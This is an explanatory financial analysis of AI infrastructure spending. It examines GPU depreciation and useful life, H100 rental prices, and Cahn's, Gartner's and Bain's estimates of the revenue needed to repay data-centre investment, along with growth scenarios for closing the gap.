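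Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, sees two problems in the accounting rules, though he doesn't find the companies' estimates unreasonable. One is that a company that changes its estimate doesn't correct the depreciation it has already charged. Suppose it buys a server for $100, expects it to last four years and charges $25 a year. If it raises the estimate to six years after the second year, it spreads the remaining $50 over four more years, at $12.50 a year.

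| Estimate | Years 1 and 2 | Years 3 and 4 | Years 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years throughout | $25 a year | $25 a year | $0 |
| Six years throughout | $16.70 a year | $16.70 a year | $16.70 a year |
| Four years, extended to six after year 2 | $25 a year | $12.50 a year | $12.50 a year |

After a company extends a server's estimated life to six years, the yearly depreciation charge is lower than if it had estimated six years from the start. Profits therefore look better than normal for a while, and the charge understates the yearly cost of replacing the server. Shortening the estimated life has the reverse effect.

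Cooper is also concerned that US rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately. Suppose a $100 rack contains $70 of chips that last four years and $30 of power and cooling equipment that lasts twelve. Depreciating the parts separately gives an expense of $20 a year for the first four years, but using a single six-year life for the whole rack gives only $16.70. An outsider who sees only the six-year figure can't tell how long the company expects the chips to last.

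### Do old chips wear out or lose their value?

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the collapse of US mortgages in 2008, argued in late 2025 that technology companies were overstating their profits by overestimating how long their chips last, and called this one of the "common frauds of the modern era". He expected chips to be obsolete after two or three years, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports his estimate that the largest companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

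Burry's figure works out at about $59 billion a year. In Exponential View's test, cutting the life of computing equipment from six years to three adds $17 billion a quarter to depreciation, or $69 billion a year. Burry's total is therefore plausible if the useful life he assumes is right. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* calls one to three years realistic. The investment firm Research Affiliates argues that if the economic life is closer to three years than five, much of what companies report as investment is maintenance that they must repeat to stay competitive.

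Chips rarely break that early. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) lists the dates on which cloud companies retired older Nvidia chips. Google Cloud and Microsoft stopped offering the K80 after about seven years. Microsoft kept the V100 for eight years, and Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after launch. The chips still worked in each case.

Zeoli also corrects a widely quoted failure rate of 9 percent a year from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. Meta had counted interruptions to the training run, many of which engineers could fix with a restart. At Delta, a US research cluster with 1,056 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, operators replaced six, which works out to 0.36 percent a year for the A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s, although the H100 record covers only 146 days.

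A working chip can still lose its value if newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Rental prices are better evidence of this than retirement dates. Business Engineer gives prices for one-year contracts on the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. The last column shows the hourly price multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year.

| Date | Price per hour | Share of launch price | Rent for a full year |
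|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | $3.05 | 100% | $26,700 |
| Mid-2025 | $1.70 | 56% | $14,900 |
| Mid-2026 | $2.40 | 79% | $21,000 |

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, also found a 40 percent rise in rent, but puts the low point in October 2025. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, depreciation over six years is $8,300 a year, which even the lowest rent easily covered. Over three years it is $16,700 a year, more than the 2025 rent but less than the 2026 rent. The rent also has to pay for the building, electricity and staff.

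The H100 has already outlasted the shortest predictions. Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had not retired any of its six-year-old A100 servers, because customers still wanted them. SiliconANGLE describes owners moving chips to lighter work as they age, so a chip that no longer suits training the largest models can still answer customers' requests. Nadella said in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

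Some owners recover their money much faster than their accounts assume. Azhar calculated from SpaceX's share prospectus that the company had spent about $26 billion on the computing it rents to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month would cover that in 21 months, before running costs, whereas depreciation over a six-year life would be only $4.3 billion a year. Anthropic's contract doesn't guarantee that it will stay for those 21 months.

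### Why high rents do not settle the dispute

Blockworks interprets the H100's rent as evidence that the chip has kept nearly 80 percent of its value, but a chip's value also depends on how much longer it can be rented out. A chip that brings in 80 percent of its original rent after four years is worth much less than 80 percent of its original price if it has only two or three years of use left.

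The rent also reflects a shortage. Azhar attributes the H100's recovery to demand for computing that exceeded the supply of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer design. SemiAnalysis estimates that Blackwell produces up to 30 times as many tokens per second as the older chips did a year earlier, though part of that gain comes from software, which can speed up old chips too. If customers could rent as many Blackwells as they wanted, they would pay far less for an H100. DSHR's Blog (2026) makes this point and quotes Burry, who says that people who cite fully booked old chips confuse "physical utilization with value creation".

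Prices moved in different directions in mid-2026, leaving it unclear how long the shortage would last. By the end of June, the spot price of an H100, which is the price of renting one without a long commitment, had fallen 40 percent from its May peak, according to The AI Daily Brief. Meanwhile, Amazon had raised the price of chips reserved in advance by 20 percent. SemiAnalysis interpreted the two changes as a sign that serious buyers were switching to longer contracts, not that demand was falling.

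Even if chips last six years, straight-line depreciation can make the owners of new chips look more profitable than they are. Zeoli argues that chips earn most of their money early and that equal yearly charges don't reflect this. In an invented example, the rent on a $100 chip falls from $40 in the first year to $8 in the sixth.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
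| Rent | $40 | $32 | $24 | $16 | $12 | $8 | $132 |
| Profit, equal yearly charges | $23 | $15 | $7 | −$1 | −$5 | −$9 | $32 |
| Profit, charges in proportion to rent | $10 | $8 | $6 | $4 | $3 | $2 | $32 |

(The table leaves out running costs and rounds each amount.)

The chip earns $32 over its life under either method, but equal charges put all of the profit in the first three years. A company that has bought most of its chips recently would report high profits now and low ones later, even if it had estimated the chips' lifespan correctly. The H100's rent has so far fallen much less than in this example, but it could start to fall in the same way if supply catches up with demand.

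Meta's chips are harder to judge because Meta doesn't rent them out, so they have no rental price. Rajgopal chose the company for that reason and because it has published more than its rivals about how many chips it has. He reconstructed its fleet from public data. He argues that an old chip still being in use doesn't prove that its accounting life is right or that the investment earns enough. He wants Meta to publish a table of its fleet that investors could audit, so that they can test the two questions separately.

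## Estimates of the revenue needed to repay the spending

Analysts have estimated how much customers must eventually pay for the equipment to be a good investment, which a comparison of one quarter's sales with one quarter's depreciation doesn't show. Their estimates cover different periods. David Cahn estimates that one year's equipment must bring in $1.5 trillion over its whole life. Gartner's estimate is $8.5 trillion for all the years to 2030, and the consulting firm Bain's is $6 trillion for 2031 alone.

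### Cahn's two doublings

Cahn starts with Nvidia's expected data-centre sales for the coming fourth quarter, scaled up to a year. The table shows his calculation worked backwards from the July result, then repeated with the $107.6 billion of data-centre sales that Nvidia reported in November 2026.

| Step | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre sales, annual rate | $375 billion | $430 billion |
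| Doubled, for the rest of the data centre | $750 billion | $860 billion |
| Doubled again, for a 50 percent margin | $1.5 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

The $1.7 trillion estimate is slightly low by Cahn's own method, because it uses Nvidia's sales from a completed quarter instead of a forecast for the next one. Those sales were already about 15 percent above the level Cahn used for his July figure.

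Cahn has changed how he describes both doublings. In his 2024 article for Sequoia Capital, the first doubling covered energy as well as buildings and backup generators. In 2026 he describes it as capital spending only, so the margin has to cover electricity. The margin originally went to the company that rents the chips, such as a start-up buying computing from Microsoft. It now has to be enough for both the hyperscaler and the company that sells the AI product.

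The investment bank Goldman Sachs publishes cost assumptions that can be used to check the first doubling. An Nvidia Rubin chip costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 kilowatts with cooling and other equipment. The building costs $54,000 per chip at $15 million per megawatt, and new power supply costs another $9,000 at $2,500 per kilowatt. The total is $143,500, or 1.8 times the price of the chip and server.

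Goldman Sachs assumes that Nvidia receives 75 percent of what companies spend on computing equipment, and that 15 percent of the data-centre space needed in 2026 already exists. Under these assumptions, total spending is about 2.2 times Nvidia's sales. Applying that ratio to the November figures gives nearly $1 trillion of spending and $1.9 trillion of required revenue. Cahn expects his own shortcut to underestimate spending by a growing amount, because it omits Google's chips and the rising price of memory.

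He also reaches $1.5 trillion by doubling the roughly $750 billion in most forecasts of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026. The $750 billion includes spending unrelated to AI but leaves out the neoclouds, so these two errors partly cancel out.

### A lifetime total for one year's spending

The $1.5 trillion is twice the spending it is based on. Cahn's $3 trillion total is the sum of his four estimates since 2023, and customers have the whole life of the equipment to pay it. Some press accounts wrongly reported the first figure as the amount companies were spending and the second as the revenue they needed in 2026.

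| Date of estimate | Lifetime revenue required | Per year over five years |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $200 billion | $40 billion |
| June 2024 | $600 billion | $120 billion |
| June 2025 | $840 billion | $168 billion |
| July 2026 | $1,500 billion | $300 billion |
| Together | $3,140 billion | $628 billion |

Repaying the rounded total of $3 trillion over five years requires $600 billion of revenue a year. Exponential View put revenue at $188 billion for the twelve months to October 2026, or 31 percent of that amount. The October run rate of $345 billion is 58 percent of it.

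The 31 percent figure is too harsh because companies had not yet bought all the equipment at the start of those twelve months. Applying each estimate only from the date Cahn made it is fairer.

| Period | Required | Actual | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar 2025 | about $250 billion | about $60 billion | 24% |
| Twelve months to October 2026 | about $415 billion | $188 billion | 45% |
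| October 2026, annual rate | $628 billion | $345 billion | 55% |

Revenue was therefore well short of Cahn's standard throughout, although the share it covered more than doubled in under two years. Exponential View may have widened its definition of revenue in that time, which would explain part of the increase. The shortfalls also accumulate, because equipment that earned too little in 2025 has fewer years left to make up the difference.

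The $3 trillion figure is probably too high because each of Cahn's four estimates uses Nvidia's run rate, which was higher than its actual sales for the year. Cahn writes in a footnote that twelve-month totals would be more precise but considers $3 trillion "the right ballpark". Exponential View expects cumulative AI spending beyond the pre-boom trend to reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2026. Doubling that gives $2 trillion, or $400 billion a year over five years. October's revenue run rate would cover 86 percent of that annual amount.

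Cahn's earlier articles also compared the lifetime revenue required with a single year's revenue. In 2023 he generously assumed that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each earn $10 billion a year from AI and that six other companies would each earn $5 billion. He still found a "$125B hole" for each year of capital spending, and in 2024 he put the hole at $500 billion.

This subtraction is sound only when spending is the same every year. Suppose a firm buys one $100 server each year, and each server earns $40 a year for five years. From the fifth year on, the firm has five servers and collects $200 a year, which equals the lifetime revenue of one server. In its first year it collects only $40, so the subtraction gives a hole of $160, even though the server will go on to earn its full $200. AI companies have increased their spending every year since 2023, so this effect explains part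 of the holes Cahn calculated.

### Repaying capital at a chosen return

A 50 percent margin is a rule of thumb. Investors usually decide what return they want each year and work out the payment that would provide it. Let K be the money spent, r the yearly return and n the number of years the equipment earns. The equal yearly payment is:

Payment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The formula assumes that money received later is worth less. An investor who can earn r elsewhere values a payment due in t years at the payment divided by (1 + r)^t. The formula comes from setting the sum of those values over all n years equal to K. For a $100 server with a 12 percent return over five years, the annual payment is $27.74.

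| Year | Owed at start | 12% return | Payment | Owed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $12.00 | $27.74 | $84.26 |
| 2 | $84.26 | $10.11 | $27.74 | $66.63 |
| 3 | $66.63 | $8.00 | $27.74 | $46.89 |
| 4 | $46.89 | $5.63 | $27.74 | $24.77 |
| 5 | $24.77 | $2.97 | $27.74 | $0.00 |

The payment must be left over after the costs of electricity, repairs and staff. The hypothetical server brought in $30 a year after those costs, slightly more than $27.74, so its owner earned a return of about 15 percent.

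Repaying $750 billion of spending on the same terms would take $208 billion a year, or $1.04 trillion over five years. The next table shows how the yearly payment changes with the return and the life of the equipment.

| Return | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $250 billion | $188 billion | $150 billion | $125 billion |
| 8% | $291 billion | $226 billion | $188 billion | $162 billion |
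| 12% | $312 billion | $247 billion | $208 billion | $182 billion |

Five years is too short a lifetime to assume for the buildings. If 40 percent of the money is spent on buildings that last 14 years, and the rest on equipment that lasts five, the payment falls from $208 billion to $170 billion. This saving depends on the buildings staying useful after the first set of chips, whose replacements may draw more power.

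The formula also shows that Cahn's margin leaves little for other costs and profits. His $1.5 trillion comes to $300 billion a year over five years. If the owners take $208 billion a year of that for their capital, $92 billion is left for electricity, staff, model research and the profits of the labs and application companies. On these terms, Cahn's estimate of the revenue needed is fairly low.

### Gartner's $8.5 trillion

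Gartner (2026) calculated that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover capital spending, financing costs and a 12 percent return. It expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, or 42 percent of that. Gartner forecasts spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026).

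Gartner's deadline makes the requirement harder to meet, because much of the equipment will still be new in 2030. The repayment formula gives a rough estimate of how much would be due by then. Hong reports $7.5 trillion of spending from 2025 through 2030, approaching $2 trillion a year by the end. The table assumes that spending rises steadily in line with those figures, that equipment lasts five years and that the first payment is due in the year of purchase.

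| Year bought | Spending | Payments due by the end of 2030 | Amount due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.50 trillion | 5 | $0.69 trillion |
| 2026 | $1.00 trillion | 5 | $1.39 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.10 trillion | 4 | $1.22 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.35 trillion | 3 | $1.12 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.65 trillion | 2 | $0.92 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.90 trillion | 1 | $0.53 trillion |
| Together | $7.50 trillion | | $5.9 trillion |

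The owners would be due about $5.9 trillion by the end of 2030 and another $4.5 trillion later. If running costs take a quarter of revenue, as they do for the hypothetical server, the owners need $7.8 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030. Gartner's $8.5 trillion is high but not unreasonable if it includes running costs. If it doesn't, Gartner must expect owners to recover their money in less than five years.

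Gartner does not expect the 12 percent return before the end of 2032, so part of the $4.9 trillion gap may be revenue that comes late. In *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, Cooter (2026) concludes from the Gartner and Bain estimates that much of the investment will never make a return. Neither estimate goes that far, since both allow for new revenue or a longer wait.

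Companies must write down assets that can no longer earn back their cost (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). Gartner estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of spending will be at risk of write-downs by the end of 2030. If spending follows the path above and equipment has a six-year life, owners would have about $3.9 trillion of equipment on their books at that date. Gartner's figure covers most of that total, so it is better read as the amount exposed to write-downs than as an expected loss.

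### Is the $4.4 trillion yearly or cumulative?

Hong also reports Gartner's forecast that revenue from AI software, services and consumer products will reach $4.4 trillion "by 2030", with no more than 30 percent of it booked against the capital investment. "By 2030" could mean the revenue in 2030 alone or the total up to then.

A yearly figure fits Gartner's other numbers much better. Thirty percent of $4.4 trillion is $1.3 trillion, which would contradict Gartner's maximum of $3.6 trillion if it were the total for all the years to 2030. If it is the amount for 2030 alone, the owners' revenue would have to grow about 50 percent a year from 2025 to add up to $3.6 trillion, and AI revenue has been growing faster than that.

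In May, Gartner (2026) predicted $2.59 trillion of AI spending in 2026, with more than 45 percent going to infrastructure and up to $1.4 trillion to everything else. A cumulative $4.4 trillion from 2025 to 2030 would average only about $730 billion a year, roughly half of that $1.4 trillion.

Comparing the $4.4 trillion with the $8.5 trillion therefore sets one year's sales against several years' costs, and counts money that the owners of the equipment will not receive.

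### Bain's $6 trillion a year

Bain published its estimate in September 2026, in Quinn (2026), *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*. According to Dina (2026), *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031. It assumes that capital spending is 25 percent of the industry's revenue, in line with trends among cloud providers, so the industry would need annual revenue of $6 trillion ($1.5 trillion divided by 0.25).

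Cloud companies have usually spent 25 percent of their revenue on capital, and Bain uses that ratio to test what the industry can afford. Under this test, the industry needs $4 of revenue per dollar of capital spending, twice as much as under Cahn's. If the industry spent $1.5 trillion every year, it would need $3 trillion of annual revenue at Cahn's 50 percent margin.

Companies can exceed Bain's ratio of capital spending to revenue for a while if they have other income. Meta's capital spending was 54 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the ratio could also be too lenient, because it is based on cloud providers' sales. If labs and application companies keep a quarter of what customers pay, customers would have to spend $8 trillion for cloud providers to receive $6 trillion.

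Bain then adds up where the money might come from.

| Source | Possible revenue a year by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | $0.2–0.4 trillion |
| Business uses, such as programming, sales and customer service | $1.0–1.4 trillion |
| Chatbots that carry adverts and replace much of web search | $0.1–0.2 trillion or more |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | $0.4 trillion |
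| Robots, simulations and digital copies of real machines | $0.9 trillion |
| Still to find | $2.7–3.4 trillion |

Bain gets its $4.2 trillion shortfall by subtracting only the first two rows, at the top of their ranges, from the $6 trillion. Even with the other markets Bain names, about half of the $6 trillion has no source other than products that don't exist yet, such as AI-designed drugs and battery materials.

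For its $0.9 trillion from robots and simulations, Bain assumes that AI cuts the cost of research and manufacturing by 10 percent. If that figure is the saving itself, AI companies would collect all of it only if their customers paid them every dollar they saved. If customers kept half, the revenue shortfall would grow by $450 billion.

David Crawford, who chairs Bain's technology practice, said that paying for the infrastructure would require adding about one percentage point to the world's annual growth rate. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so an extra percentage point each year for five years comes to about $6 trillion, the full amount Bain says is needed. On this view, productivity gains that only move money from one company to another would not be enough.

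Bain's estimate of the revenue needed has also tripled in a year. In September 2025, Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* put the need at $2 trillion a year by 2030 and the shortfall at $800 billion. Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth* reported that this forecast assumed more than $500 billion of annual data-centre investment, or about 25 percent of revenue, roughly the same ratio as in the newer estimate. Bain's method did not change, but its forecast of spending tripled, while the revenue it could identify from existing uses went from about $1.2 trillion, including savings, to between $1.2 trillion and $1.8 trillion.

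### How much of the customers' money reaches the data centres

Gartner puts data-centre owners' share of AI revenue at 30 percent, far below Exponential View's estimate of about three quarters for the first quarter of 2026. The gap Gartner calculates depends on this share more than on anything else. The table keeps Gartner's forecast of total AI revenue and changes only the owners' share.

| Owners' share | Their revenue through 2030 | Compared with $8.5 trillion |
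|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3.6 trillion | $4.9 trillion short |
| 50% | $6.0 trillion | $2.5 trillion short |
| 71% | $8.5 trillion | equal |
| 75% | $9.0 trillion | $0.5 trillion over |

However, Exponential View's share can't validly be applied to Gartner's forecast in this way, because Gartner's revenue total includes services and Exponential View's leaves out consulting. Suppose a bank spends $100 on an AI project, of which $60 pays consultants and $40 pays for the use of a model. The lab keeps $10 of the $40 and passes $30 to a cloud company. The cloud company's share is 30 percent of the whole project but 75 percent of what the bank paid for the model.

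The rent that labs pay for training capacity, partly with investors' money, also raises the owners' share in Exponential View's figures.

Gartner's share may also be too low because AI companies that own no equipment pay rent to companies that do. Gartner predicts that companies with significant infrastructure will earn less than half of AI revenue, because most AI companies own little equipment. But Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure equalled 57 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Gartner allocates revenue by which company records the sale, it leaves out most of that spending.

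One of Gartner's forecasts suggests that it does leave out much of this rent. Gibson reports that Gartner expects spending on AI computing rented as a cloud service to be $66 billion in 2027 and $174 billion in 2030. Anthropic alone had promised to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, mostly for computing. Either Gartner's category excludes the labs' largest contracts, or its forecast is far too low. Gartner also uses this forecast to predict that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, so that prediction is weaker than it appears.

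Even so, the owners' actual share of revenue in 2030 will probably be below three quarters. Their share has been falling in Exponential View's figures, and Anthropic spends far less on computing per dollar of revenue than it did in early 2025. A lab becomes profitable largely by passing on less of its revenue, which makes it harder for its suppliers to recover their spending.

### How far each assumption moves the answer

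All of these estimates can be applied to the same $750 billion of spending. In the rows with a 12 percent return, the owners need $277 billion of revenue a year, assuming a five-year life and running costs of a quarter of that revenue.

| Method | Customers' spending needed per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cahn's 50 percent margin | $300 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 12 percent return, three quarters reaching owners | $370 billion | $1.8 trillion |
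| Bain's 25 percent ratio | $600 billion | $3.0 trillion |
| 12 percent return, 30 percent reaching owners | $925 billion | $4.6 trillion |

The largest revenue requirement is three times the smallest, although the companies buy the same equipment in every case. Raising the owners' share of revenue from 30 percent to 75 percent cuts the amount customers must pay by 60 percent. Accepting an 8 percent return instead of 12 percent cuts it by only 10 percent, and using the chips for a sixth year cuts it by 12 percent. Critics and defenders of the spending have argued mostly about how long chips last. If chips last only three years, the yearly payment would rise by half, but the difference between five years and six is small compared with the uncertainty over the owners' share.

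The estimates also assume that companies spend what they plan to. Forecasts of that spending are closer together than forecasts of revenue.

| Source | Period | AI capital spending | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2026–2031 | $7.6 trillion | about $1.3 trillion |
| Gartner | 2026–2030 | about $7 trillion | about $1.4 trillion |
| Bain | to 2030 | $5–6.5 trillion | about $1.0–1.3 trillion |

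Bain's range covers nearly 150 gigawatts of new capacity, at $33 billion to $43 billion per gigawatt. Goldman Sachs' chip, building and power costs total about $40 billion per gigawatt, so the two firms agree on unit cost as well as on scale.

Companies can reduce their spending plans if customers don't pay, although existing purchase commitments limit how quickly. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year after 2026 instead of rising towards $2 trillion, the total from 2025 to 2030 would be $5.5 trillion instead of $7.5 trillion. Gartner's revenue requirement would fall roughly in proportion, to $6.2 trillion. With less computing to sell, the companies might also earn less than Gartner's $3.6 trillion, in which case the gap between the two would shrink by less than the requirement.

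Every method also assumes that AI sales must pay for all the equipment. If a fifth of it paid for itself in other ways, as Meta's chips can through advertising, the revenue required from AI customers would be a fifth lower.

The margin is the hardest assumption to test in advance, since it depends on competition. Cahn argued in 2024 that computing was becoming a commodity, and that companies with high fixed costs and no monopoly, such as airlines, usually see prices fall until they barely cover the cost of one more sale. Railway owners, he said, could charge more because few lines connect the same two cities. He also thought buyers were overestimating how well the H100 would hold its value. So far, a shortage of computing has kept H100 rents high. If supply catches up and Cahn is right about competition, customers will pay less for each hour of computing, and owners will have to sell many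 more hours to recover their spending.

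## Whether growth can close the gap before the equipment wears out

A chip that a company pays for in 2026 brings in most of its revenue between 2027 and 2031, so revenue trails spending while spending keeps rising. Sales have to grow fast enough to cover the cost of the chips in the five or six years before they need replacing.

### From payment to revenue

New equipment doesn't start earning at once. Thoelcke reports that it takes months to turn spending into usable computing, and that the chief executive of Vertiv, a data-centre equipment maker, blames shortages of power, permits and skilled workers. Customers then need time to adopt the technology. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), technologies that spread through the whole economy usually get better and cheaper first, then companies adopt them and invest, and productivity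 measurably rises only later.

Revenue is most fairly compared with spending on the equipment that produced it. Exponential View's figures imply about $465 billion of AI spending up to the end of 2025 and another $535 billion in 2026. Revenue for the twelve months to October 2026 was $188 billion, or 35 percent of the 2026 spending, but much of the equipment bought that year was not yet working. Compared with spending up to the end of 2025, revenue was 40 cents per dollar, the same return as the invented $100 server that earns $40 a year. At that rate, revenue over five years would total $2 for each dollar spent, which would meet Cahn's standard.

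This result is generous, because some chips bought in early 2026 were in use by the summer. If all equipment went into use the day it was paid for, revenue would be about 30 cents a year per dollar spent, or $1.50 over five years. The revenue also includes rent that labs paid with investors' money.

The next table shows how much revenue the industry needs to keep earning 40 cents per dollar as it buys more equipment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will spend $1,090 billion in 2027. For that year, the table uses this estimate minus the roughly $150 billion a year they spent before the boom.

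| End of year | AI equipment paid for so far | Revenue needed in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $465 billion | $186 billion |
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | $400 billion |
| 2027 | about $1.9 trillion | about $780 billion |

In 2027, sales need to average only 16 percent more than October's annualized rate of $345 billion. In 2028, they need to nearly double again.

### The arithmetic of catching up

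Suppose the industry needs three times its current revenue. Suppose also that its revenue triples every year, while the revenue it needs doubles because companies keep buying more equipment.

| Year | Revenue | Revenue needed | Share covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $300 | 33% | $200 |
| 1 | $300 | $600 | 50% | $300 |
| 2 | $900 | $1,200 | 75% | $300 |
| 3 | $2,700 | $2,400 | 113% | none |

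The dollar gap between revenue and spending is larger after one year than at the start, even though revenue is growing faster in percentage terms. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence that the spending won't pay off.

If required revenue is s times actual revenue, and the two grow by factors of b and a each year, the time until they meet is:

Years = ln(s) / ln(a / b)

For s = 3, a = 3 and b = 2, this gives 2.7 years. The last column of the next table starts from a smaller shortfall of 1.8, the ratio of Cahn's standard to October's revenue rate.

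| Revenue grows each year | Required revenue grows each year | Years to close a threefold shortfall | Years to close a 1.8-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 times | 2 times | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 2 times | 2 times | never | never |

Closing the gap isn't quite enough to repay the oldest chips. In the example where the gap closes in 2.7 years, equipment bought at the start covers 33, 50, 75, 113 and 169 percent of its yearly requirement over a five-year life, an average of 88 percent. Its owner falls slightly short even though the industry as a whole has caught up. Equipment bought a year later does much better. The calculation optimistically assumes that old chips earn as much per dollar of cost as new ones.

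Companies could slow the growth in required revenue without cutting their yearly AI budgets. If spending stayed at $535 billion a year after 2026, the total cost of the equipment in use would grow by 54 percent in 2027, 35 percent in 2028 and 26 percent in 2029.

### How much growth the published estimates require

Critics think AI revenue must grow very quickly to cover the spending. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, the Stanford economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) estimate that six companies have spent $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. They estimate that the companies would need $2.4 trillion of revenue over the next six years to break even on that spending, or $3.8 trillion to match the returns on their existing businesses. In the next year, the companies would need $520 billion to $850 billion, about 3 to 4.5 times what they earned this year.

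In the original analysis, AI revenue needs to triple or quadruple next year only, but Peck reports that it must do so every year for a decade. Tripling about $180 billion every year for ten years would bring annual revenue to nearly 90 times the world's present economic output.

In October, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) reported in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that several independent estimates agreed on $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030. They describe this as five to six times what companies earn now, but their September figures imply a much larger multiple, so the growth required depends on the figure used for current revenue.

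| Starting revenue | Growth needed each year to 2030 |
|---|---|
| About $500 billion, as "five to six times" implies | 50–57% |
| $345 billion, Exponential View's October rate | 62–72% |
| About $180 billion, from the September analysis | 91–102% |

All of these rates are far below the industry's growth over the past year, when revenue rose 4.2-fold. But companies would have to sustain them for four years, from a much larger base.

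Older forecasts of both spending and revenue now look too low. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) projected nearly $4 trillion of spending and just under $2 trillion of revenue by 2030, with yearly revenue overtaking spending in 2032. Less than a year later, Bernstein and Cummings were citing forecasts of $5.7 trillion of spending by six companies alone. Revenue has also beaten expectations, but faster sales growth encourages companies to build more, which raises the revenue they need to cover their spending.

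### Reasons to expect enough growth

Epoch AI attributes revenue growth to both better models and wider use of existing ones. If models stopped improving, it expects revenue would keep rising for a while as more people adopted them. It also argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $300 billion a year in revenue by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops then. At their pace from July to October 2026, the two labs would reach $300 billion in about eight months.

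A trillion dollars a year in revenue would be enough to repay the equipment bought up to 2027, by the 40-cent standard, but it is less than half of what the October estimates require by 2030. The rest would have to come from new uses. Epoch AI expects growth to come in bursts, each starting when models become good enough for a new kind of work, as happened with chatbots and coding agents. The next could come from larger software projects or general office work. Revenue from these new uses is the least certain part of the optimistic case, because the next burst hasn't happened yet.

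The evidence of unmet demand is stronger. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that the company was "largely sold out through 2027", according to Thoelcke. Prices for its older Nvidia chips rose 30 to 50 percent in a quarter. Oracle's AI chips were in use 97.9 percent of the time, and customers whose contracts expired paid 20 percent more to renew them. Customers with little use for the computing would not have paid more to keep old chips.

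The television presenter Jim Cramer added that Intrator had told him demand for 2027 was ten times what CoreWeave could supply. That figure deserves less weight because a customer that asks three cloud companies for the same capacity is counted in all three companies' demand. Full data centres also don't prove that end customers are paying, since the largest tenants are labs that spend investors' money on training. CoreWeave itself made a loss that quarter even though it was sold out.

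### Reasons to expect too little

The labs' growth seems to be slowing as they get bigger. Their combined run rate rose from $30 billion to about $55 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and then took around four months to double again, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. OpenAI's later correction would make the four-month figure somewhat longer. At the pace of the following autumn, doubling would take about six and a half months.

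Epoch AI describes a path for a maturing industry in which growth falls from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50 percent, then to 20 or 30 percent. The table applies that path to October's $345 billion for the whole industry, with and without the threefold year.

| Annual revenue rate in October | If sales triple in the next year | If sales only double in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
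| 2028 | $2.1 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2029 | $3.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 2030 | $3.9 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

The last growth rate is 25 percent. The industry passes the $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion requirement a year early if sales triple in the next year, and misses it by at least $0.8 trillion if they double. One more year of very fast growth would affect the result more than most of the disagreements about margins and the equipment's useful life.

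Falling prices make revenue growth harder. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that prices fall 94 percent a year. At that rate, customers have to use about 17 times as much each year to keep spending the same amount, and 50 times as much to triple it. Usage has roughly kept up so far, mostly because customers have moved to better models and to agents that do more computing. Dubach points out in *AI Capex Arms Race* that lower prices can increase demand and still hurt chip owners, because they have less time to earn back what they paid for the chips they already have.

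Cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, also put pressure on the labs' revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft was considering the Chinese model DeepSeek for one of its AI agents as costs grew. Bernstein and Cummings cite AT&T as a large company moving more of its work to open models. A company that switches still needs chips to run the model, so the labs lose revenue first, which then makes it harder for them to keep their commitments to the data-centre owners.

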